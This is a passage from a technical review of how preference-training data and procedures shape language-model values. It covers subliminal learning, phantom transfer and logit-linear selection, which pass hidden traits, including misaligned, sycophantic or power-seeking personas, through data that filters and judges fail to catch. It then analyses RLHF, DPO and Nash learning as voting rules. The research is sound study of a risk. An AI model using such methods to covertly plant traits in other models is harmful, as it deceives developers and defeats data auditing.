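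The content of the refusals may also have contributed. In the report's example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises and invites another question without mentioning viruses, so it would fit almost any prompt. The model's own refusal names the subject. Training a model to prefer the generic refusal could plausibly make it refuse harmless requests too.

The self-generated scheme is a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. The system prompt produces a behaviour, and training without the prompt makes it permanent. Researchers have used the same method to pass on behaviours that do not appear in the training text.

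### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt or fine-tuning to give a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls. They prompted the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same model as the teacher. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before fine-tuning. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait did not show the same increase.

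The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A student trained on the reasoning of a *misaligned* teacher, one that tended to give harmful or hostile answers, became misaligned itself, although the team had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Neither language models acting as classifiers nor the researchers reading the data could reliably detect the traits in it.

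Traits usually passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. But Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different models. After they trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, it named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences did so in 57–80%.

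Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for the condition. If teacher and student share a starting point, one sufficiently small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. For squared error, the argument is short. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change $d$. Pick any inputs at all, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on those inputs respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J d$, and the overlap between the two changes is

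$$d \cdot \big(\eta\, J^\top J d\big) = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change $d$ came from a gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. A student with a different starting point would have a different $J$, so the product would no longer be a square.

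A small image classifier shows the effect without any language. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using the first ten. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher then trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits, although it never trains on an image of a digit or a label.

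The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeats the digit experiment over many steps and attributes the transfer to continued alignment between the gradient for matching the teacher and the gradient for the trait. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be, so the trait could be too weak to detect in the student.

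It also does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student, so $d$ is zero. For this case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt has roughly the effect of adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add this vector without the prompt.

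### Hidden signals in ordinary answers

In *phantom transfer*, the teacher answers everyday instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers. Its system prompt makes it favour a target such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. Rules and a judge model remove every answer that refers to the target, and the judge is told to flag even subtle signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still name the target more often when asked for a favourite country, religion or president. These preferences are closer to political and religious values than a favourite animal is.

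Phantom transfer works even when teacher and student come from different model families, which suggests that the text itself carries some meaning. Feng and colleagues found evidence of this in the Catholicism data, where about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge model, using the original instructions, rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. In the most restricted training condition, students trained on a new set of answers filtered by this judge named Catholicism about half as often. Imperfect filtering therefore explains part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

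### Logit-linear selection

Hidden traits can also come from ordinary preference pairs that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced *logit-linear selection* (LLS), which picks a subset of an existing preference dataset. The developer writes a system prompt $s$ that describes the desired trait, such as "You really love owls", and uses a language model $\pi$ to score each pair:

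$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The score measures how far the system prompt shifts the model towards the chosen response. For example, without the prompt, the model might give the chosen answer to a question about repairing a bicycle a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −28. With the owl prompt, the values become −29.9 and −28.1. The chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's is therefore −1.8 with the prompt and −2 without it, so the score is 0.2. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them with DPO, without the system prompt.

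The DPO loss helps explain why this works. If the policy is the model with the system prompt and the reference is the same model without it, the score is exactly $g_w - g_l$, and the DPO loss falls as this gap grows. LLS therefore keeps the pairs on which an owl-loving model would already have a low loss. The student can lower its loss on all of them by behaving as though the prompt were present.

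A score of 0.2 is tiny, so the method relies on adding up many small effects. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \psi(x,y),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here $\psi$ turns a prompt and response into a vector, and $\phi$ does the same for a system prompt. About 10,000 coordinates capture much of the structure, which is few compared with the number of possible texts. Loving owls corresponds to the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Nearly every pair points slightly along or against that direction. These small components largely cancel in the full dataset, but they all point the same way in the selected subset.

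Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe the experiments. The researchers removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour and tested each student without the system prompt. The traits included a favourite animal, answering in a particular language, and a harmful or power-seeking persona. One system prompt was an instruction to respond in Spanish. The selected pairs contained no Spanish, but the student trained on them answered in Spanish.

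The method selects preference pairs without changing their labels. When Feng and colleagues repeated it, they scored 1.55 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, dropped those that mentioned owls, and kept 37,209 with their original labels. Every label in such a subset can accurately record which answer people preferred, yet the trained model acquires a trait that none of those people expressed.

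Preference pairs selected for a trait, unlike number sequences, also affect models unrelated to the one that selected them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 preference data, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. They trained five student models on the selected pairs, four of them unrelated to the OLMo model. All five showed more of the target trait than they had before training, and more than students trained on a random subset.

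Blank and colleagues had much less success when they used LLS to look for the most sycophantic part of a different dataset, OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs. In one configuration, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3% more than 25,000 random pairs did, and removing the high-scoring pairs did not reduce it. With random subsets of different sizes, sycophancy rose steadily with the number of pairs. The tendency therefore seems to be spread across the whole dataset, perhaps because every pair contrasts the same two models. If so, filtering out a small group of pairs would not help.

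### Adapter rank, penalties and data quantity

The gap between 3% and 87% comes from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in a matrix, while LoRA freezes the matrix and adds a correction, the *adapter*, which is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension $r$ is the adapter's *rank*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, a rank-256 adapter about 2 million, and a rank-1 adapter 8,000. A rank-1 adapter can change the matrix in only one direction.

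Feng and colleagues found that such limits increased side effects, even though they keep the student close to its starting point. In their main experiments on number sequences, the teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. As the rank rose from 1 to 256, the student acquired less of the trait for all four animals they tested.

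Other restrictions had a similar effect. An L2 penalty shrinks the adapter's entries towards zero after every update, and an L1 penalty sets many of them to exactly zero. The table gives the share of answers that named the cat after training on 10,000 sequences.

| Adapter | Penalty | Names the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 62% |
| Rank 128 | None | 0% |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 80% |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 78% |
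| Rank 256 | L1 | 71% |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 79% |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are very large. The training text was identical throughout.

Students also acquired the trait more strongly when trained on more data. With 500,000 different sequences, students of every rank acquired it strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned ones. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed a weaker preference for cats than students that had made two passes over 25,800. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise found that rank had little effect in students that process both images and text, after training on 100,000 sequences. The log-probability of the teacher's trait rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256.

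Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions. A flexible student can fit a small dataset by memorising each list of numbers, but a restricted student cannot, so it has to find one change that makes all the lists slightly more likely, such as adopting the teacher's preference. Extra data also favours simple solutions because it makes memorisation harder. Consistent with this, one or two directions per matrix carried nearly all of the preference in low-rank students, and an L2 penalty reduced a rank-128 adapter to roughly a single direction. But full fine-tuning on a million sequences produced a strong preference for owls that was spread over many directions, so a simple update is not strictly necessary.

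If simplicity is the reason, a more complicated trait should need a higher rank. The team tested this with a teacher trained to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained to match its next-token probabilities on number sequences acquired the habit best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. In a second test, the teacher had learned to count letters, and the students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions. Ranks 1 to 128 worked about equally well, and full fine-tuning gave about half the gain. Each test used only one teacher.

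These results correct *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA's settings. The paper used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one, so the low-rank models had barely begun to learn. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern with the shared learning rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank.

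However, their method probably overstates how much transfer a developer would see by accident. For each rank, they report the learning rate that produced the most transfer, provided the student still wrote coherently. Developers normally choose the rate that best predicts held-out data. Under that rule, transfer still declined with rank for cats and dolphins, but students acquired little preference for owls or dogs at any rank. In phantom transfer, the two rules gave mostly the same results.

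A trait can be present in a dataset even when students fail to acquire it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to write a given set of numbers. For Qwen, 18 of 20 searches found a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. The search also succeeded on data from Llama 3 models, whose students had barely changed under standard LoRA training. Those students did acquire the trait when the researchers either added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training or updated only the *embedding matrix*, which holds the vector for each input token.

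Whether a trait appears also depends on test conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that students trained with a default system prompt did not show the trait when tested without that prompt. A developer who tests without the prompt could therefore miss the trait and release a model that shows it in normal use.

### The effect of β on selected pairs

In LLS, the student learns through DPO, so $\beta$ is another setting that could matter. In theory, a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference model and should weaken any side effect. For pairs selected from SHP, a dataset of preferences, Feng and colleagues found this pattern:

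| β | Preference for owls |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Barely appears, though the student writes coherently |
| 0.04 | Present |
| 0.16 | Stronger at every adapter rank and under full fine-tuning |
| 0.64 | Loses some or all of the gain from 0.16 |

Results on Stack Exchange were similar, except that some students stopped writing coherently at low $\beta$. As $\beta$ increases, the hidden trait first gets stronger and then weaker, even though a higher $\beta$ is supposed to limit change. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that a smaller $\beta$ produced less drift in stance, although they kept the learning rate fixed, while Feng and colleagues tuned it for each value of $\beta$.

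The DPO gradient suggests one possible reason. DPO's weight on a pair falls to 0.05 when $\beta$ times the gap between the two responses' gains reaches about 3, which takes a gap of 19 at $\beta = 0.16$ and 150 at $\beta = 0.02$. With a small $\beta$, the loss keeps rewarding larger changes on individual pairs, so the student may fit the details of those pairs instead of adopting the mild shift they have in common. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the fall at $\beta = 0.64$, where the student's accuracy on held-out pairs was still improving.

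Standard measures of training quality would not reveal the trait to a developer. As $\beta$ increased from 0.04 to 0.16, held-out accuracy and the preference for owls both rose, so a developer who chose $\beta$ for accuracy alone would have strengthened the preference without knowing it.

The effect of adapter rank is less certain for selected pairs. An earlier forum post on the same project reported that the preference for owls grew with rank, the reverse of the trend for number sequences. In the later paper, wherever the preference appeared, it was stronger with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, and among adapters it either fell as rank increased or stayed about level. Both used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and the top 5% of Stack Exchange pairs, but their measurements differed. The post used a single story prompt, counted mentions of owls, and accepted only learning rates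 at which the student's stories were fully coherent. The paper used ten story prompts, used a judge model to detect any owl-like content, and accepted learning rates at which at least 90% of stories were coherent. It also added three datasets.

The looser coherence rule may have changed the result. If low ranks need high learning rates here too, and high rates sometimes produce broken text, a strict rule would exclude the runs in which low-rank students learn the most. Feng and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so this is a guess. The post's trend was already fragile, since it disappeared when the students had to name a favourite animal in one word.

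Regularisation is an obvious way to try to prevent hidden transfer, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates fine-tuning with a KL penalty for this purpose. The experiments by Feng and colleagues do not rule out this method, because they penalised the size of the parameter changes when training on number sequences and varied a KL coefficient only in DPO. However, their results show that a penalty can strengthen the trait it was meant to suppress, so a developer would have to test the particular combination of data, penalty and adapter.

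## When the people who gave the preferences disagree

When annotators disagree, the training procedure also determines whose preferences prevail. Suppose two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three others rank them blue, red, green. If a developer trains on all their pairwise choices, RLHF and DPO favour red, while a method called Nash learning favours blue. Voting rules can also pick different winners from the same rankings, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit voting rules.

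### Why one score cannot fit a mixed population

A population can fail to follow the Bradley–Terry model even when every person in it does. Suppose half the annotators favour immigration and score a supporting answer at 6, a balanced one at 3 and an opposing one at 0. The other half don't care and choose at random. The supporting answer then beats the balanced one 73% of the time, and the balanced one beats the opposing one 73% of the time. To match both rates, a single set of scores needs a gap of 0.98 between each answer and the next, which implies that the supporting answer beats the opposing one 88% of the time, but the true rate is 75%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

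*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences, including whether answers should mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each of the 80% of customers with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to each of the others. The average value is +1.2, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

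### Bradley–Terry fitting as a Borda count

No single score fits everyone, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

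Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of choices that favour response $a$ over response $c$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The Borda count of $a$ is $B(a) = \sum_c p(a,c)$. The Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum where its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = B(a) \quad \text{for every response } a$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Replacing $r(a)$ on the left with a variable gives the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores adds another increasing term and leaves the order unchanged.

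DPO fits the same likelihood through its implicit reward, so Shirali and colleagues get the same result for how it ranks responses by their gains over the reference model. IPO uses the Borda count directly as its reward.

The colour example comes from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). All five people prefer red to green, while three prefer blue to red and three prefer blue to green. This gives red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins the Borda count even though a majority prefers blue to either of the other colours. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They imply that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

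Without green, blue would score higher than red. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, puts red ahead of blue because everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score.

The theorem covers only the order of the scores, so $\beta$ still determines how far the model moves from the reference model. If the reference model picks each colour with a probability of one third, the optimal RLHF model at $\beta = 1$ picks red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it picks red 95% of the time and blue 5%.

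Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who favour blue claimed to prefer green to red, red's count would fall to 4 and blue would win with 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models and counted how often each scored a jailbroken response above a safe one. The rate was 4% after training on the harmlessness half, 52% after training on the helpfulness half, and 25% after training on both.

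They then used the combined data to train a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The pairs were the same, but ranking by the low end penalises responses on which the two kinds of judgement conflict. The team compared only the scores and did not train language models on them.

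### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*. It takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other, so it can represent preferences that no set of single scores can. The aim is then to find a policy that no other policy beats:

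$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The formula describes a game between two policies, where the goal of each is to win more than half of the comparisons. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

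In the colour example, the solution is to answer "blue" every time. That policy wins 60% of comparisons against red or green and ties with itself, so any policy that sometimes answers something else loses to it.

To train towards the equilibrium, the developer samples one response from the current policy and another from an opponent, and uses the preference model's prediction as the reward. Nash learning is therefore on-policy, and it normally includes a KL penalty. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

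Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the method reproduces *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that always picks the option that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. Sometimes there is no such option. If one person ranks the colours red, blue, green; another ranks them green, red, blue; and a third ranks them blue, green, red, then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red. All three colours have the same Borda count, so small chance differences in training could lead RLHF to favour any of them. The Nash policy gives each colour a probability of one third.

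A similar example by Munos and colleagues shows how sensitive this makes RLHF. It has three responses and three groups of people, whose preferences together form a cycle. When one group makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, reward maximisation without a penalty always produces one particular response. If that group grows to 34.3% and the others shrink to match, reward maximisation always produces a different one. The Nash policy's probabilities change by no more than two percentage points.

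### How the choice of pairs changes the result

Munos and colleagues explain that a reward model's score for a response is an implicit comparison with the other responses in the preference data, so changing those responses can change the score. A preference model takes both responses as input, so its prediction for a given pair should stay about the same.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses:

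| Response | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Each person's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer draws X and Y equally often. DPO ranks Y above X if Z makes up 2% of the responses drawn for comparison, but X above Y if Z makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens even with unlimited data that covers every pair.

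The reversal happens because Y barely beats X head to head, winning 50.2% of the time, while X does better against Z, winning 57.5% of the time compared with Y's 52.0%. The more often Z appears, the more X's advantage against it counts. Once Z's share reaches about 3.7%, that advantage outweighs Y's lead over X.

The trained model would change little in this case, because the fitted scores of X and Y differ by less than 0.01 on either side of the reversal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would write them almost equally often. The sampling matters more when Z is common. If all three responses are equally common in the data and equally likely under the reference model, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ makes X about twice as likely as Y, whereas a policy trained on the average scores would make Y about 150 times as likely as X.

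Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people want. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average scores, but DPO ranks medium ones first. If annotators were divided in the same way over answers that support immigration, oppose it or balance both sides, DPO would favour the balanced answer. A stance classifier would then rate the model as neutral, even though most of the annotators were partisan.

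Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases in real opinions using Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The team estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither. With uniform sampling, Borda count put the third option first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Ranking by average score put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each option appears in comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

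Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could change the Borda ranking on 306 and the top option on 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. These figures are only indirect evidence about language models, because respondents chose answers that described themselves rather than comparing pairs, so the team had to infer their scores from an assumed model of choice.

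### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much a population can lose from such mistakes. It assumes that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. The paper calls it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. If users pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6.

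A method's *distortion* is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best permitted policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

where the permitted policies are those within some fixed KL divergence of the reference model. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the utility they could have had. For large $\kappa$ and unlimited data, the bounds are:

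| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, and at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |

RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis allows the policy to be any distribution, in which case the two are equivalent.

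Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons can fail to show how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4.6 and 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other response. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority votes against it only 61% of the time, so the special response wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also tied, so the data look like coin flips and no method can pick out the special response, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other response is 0.08.

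Nash learning does as well as any method can in the worst case, and the proof is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the sigmoid satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u - v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses therefore gives $0 \le L\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}$, where $U$ is average utility, so the ratio $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{Nash}}$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is 2.34 when $\kappa$ is 4.6. Without a limit on drift, the upper bound for RLHF and DPO is $(L/\ell)^2$, about 5.5.

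A limit on drift can make RLHF much worse. The following numbers illustrate the construction Gölz and colleagues use:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 95% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Win rate against C | 5.0% | 5.9% | – |

Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never writes it. The limit on drift then rules C out, leaving only A and B. About 70% of users prefer A to B, and A's average utility is four times B's. But RLHF favours B, because the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on comparisons with C, and B does slightly better in those.

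This requires the responses in the data to differ greatly from those the reference model writes, which does happen when other models wrote them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the reference model supplies the pairs. They also show that there is no finite bound on how badly it can do if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, for example because the developer tends to pair certain responses.

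Distortion is a worst-case measure over possible populations, so a high value does not mean that RLHF serves ordinary users badly. The case against RLHF is still debated. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a newer paper titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

### Groups and proportional shares

A policy that does well on average can still serve a particular group badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines losses for each participant and group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) go further and let the policy depend on the user's groups, since chatbots with user accounts often have this information.

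If two equally large groups want opposite responses, and each user gets a utility of 1 from the response they want and 0 from the other, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5. Choosing the response by group can raise that average to 1.

Overlapping groups make this harder, because a user who is young, religious and a parent still receives a single answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, each trained on little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy from a single comparison per user. With enough data, this policy satisfies the Nash learning bound for every listed group at once, and the number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the drift limit permits, the group's distortion approaches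 1.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with other ratings. For the worst-off group, the best fixed policy had 1.08 times the utility of their method and 1.28 times that of ordinary Nash learning. So even ordinary Nash learning did much better than its worst-case bound.

Coffee is an easier case than politics, where a chatbot that defends immigration to its supporters and attacks it to its opponents would do well on this measure but behave much like a sycophantic model. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

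Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, keep one policy for everyone but want its answers to reflect the size of each group. They point out that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty both give the majority's response every time. A fully proportional policy would give each response as often as people rank it first. Social choice theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and following their first choice.

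In the colour example, the pairwise data happen to reveal those shares. At most 40% of people can rank red first, since only 40% prefer it to blue. At most 60% can rank blue first, and nobody can rank green first, so the shares must be exactly 40% and 60%. The same five people's choices therefore support at least four different models:

| Procedure | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
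| RLHF or DPO, β = 1, uniform reference model | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Pairwise data usually don't show what share of people favours each option. Suppose half of a population ranks the colours red, blue, green and the other half ranks them green, blue, red. Every pair is tied, and blue is nobody's favourite. If half instead ranks them blue, red, green and the other half green, red, blue, every pair is still tied, but blue is now the favourite of half the population. A method that learns only from win rates can't distinguish these populations, so it can't be exactly proportional for both.

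Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore work out which group shares are consistent with the data and build a policy that guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share. The policy also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. An adjustable setting shifts the policy from answering proportionally towards choosing the option that wins every head-to-head contest.

### Objections to the voting analysis

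Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that annotators see only a small sample of an unlimited set of responses, whereas voters in an election choose from a short list of candidates. Different annotators judge different pairs, and the reward model has to score text that nobody has judged. The paper argues that this makes some standard concerns about voting less important. For instance, with so many possible responses, an individual annotator has less opportunity to influence the outcome by misreporting their preferences.

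The objection limits what the Borda theorem can establish about real training. Many datasets contain one pair per prompt, and with only two responses, Borda count and majority rule always agree. A conflict like the one between red and blue can then arise only when the network generalises from one prompt to another. The theorem doesn't cover such generalisation because it lets every response have its own score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* extends some of voting theory to this case by assuming that utilities are linear functions of a response's features. Gölz and colleagues avoid the issue by analysing one prompt at a time, and list generalisation across prompts as an open problem.

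Dai and Fleisig also doubted that distortion could carry over directly, because its usual definition assumes complete ballots and no noise in people's choices. Gölz and colleagues included this noise in their model, but they still assume that everyone's utilities share one scale and that everyone chooses equally decisively. If some people answer more decisively than others, a method could wrongly treat their decisiveness as a sign of stronger preferences.

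Average utility is a disputed goal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red's victory as a failure because a majority prefers blue. But if the three people who favour blue like red almost as much, while the other two detest blue, red has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight than an average does. This harms the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it could be a safeguard if a dangerous minority holds the strongest preferences.

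Shirali and colleagues favour the average across users. More than one set of scores can fit the same preferences, and they prove that, under weak assumptions, a rule for combining the groups' scores for each response can give the same ranking for every such set only if it is a weighted sum. The proof does not determine the weights. A policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of weights a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

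Even a developer who has decided to aim for people's average preference cannot learn it from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the response they like better, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people who choose with some randomness. If the dataset links two judgements by the same person, a developer can tell indifference from a split between people with strong opposing preferences, because people with strong preferences repeat their choice and indifferent people often don't. Shirali and colleagues use these links to estimate how much preferences vary between people and to approximately correct the DPO loss.

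An exact solution needs more information, such as every group's label for every pair. With those labels, a modified DPO loss can find the best policy for the average, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. The team proves that, with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that finds the best policy must discard the pairs on which groups disagree.

The modified loss was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's data, relabelled to simulate three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The implicit rewards from ordinary DPO agreed with the average score on 67.4% of test pairs, compared with 71.7% for the modified loss. A separate reward model, trained on the same anonymous labels as ordinary DPO, agreed on 89.6%. In this experiment, training a reward model instead of using DPO made a much larger difference than correcting for disagreement.

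Shirali and colleagues suggest another approach that uses all the data. The developer trains a reward model for each group of annotators, averages the models' scores, relabels the preference pairs using the averages, and runs ordinary DPO on the relabeled pairs. The developer would need to know which group each annotator belongs to, information that preference pairs don't normally include.

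## Did the values come from the data or the procedure?

Whether a model's values came from its data or its procedure depends on what would change if the developer replaced one and kept the other. In the immigration experiments, reversing every preference label changed the model's support by 0.59 under DPO and by 0.02 under PPO. The effect of the data depended on the procedure, so neither figure is the share of the model's values that came from the data.

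### Replacing one thing at a time

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage as

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

where $Y(1)$ is the finished model's behaviour and $Y(0)$ is what its behaviour would have been without that stage's updates. A developer observes only $Y(1)$ for the released model. To find $Y(0)$, they must train a second model or estimate what it would have done.

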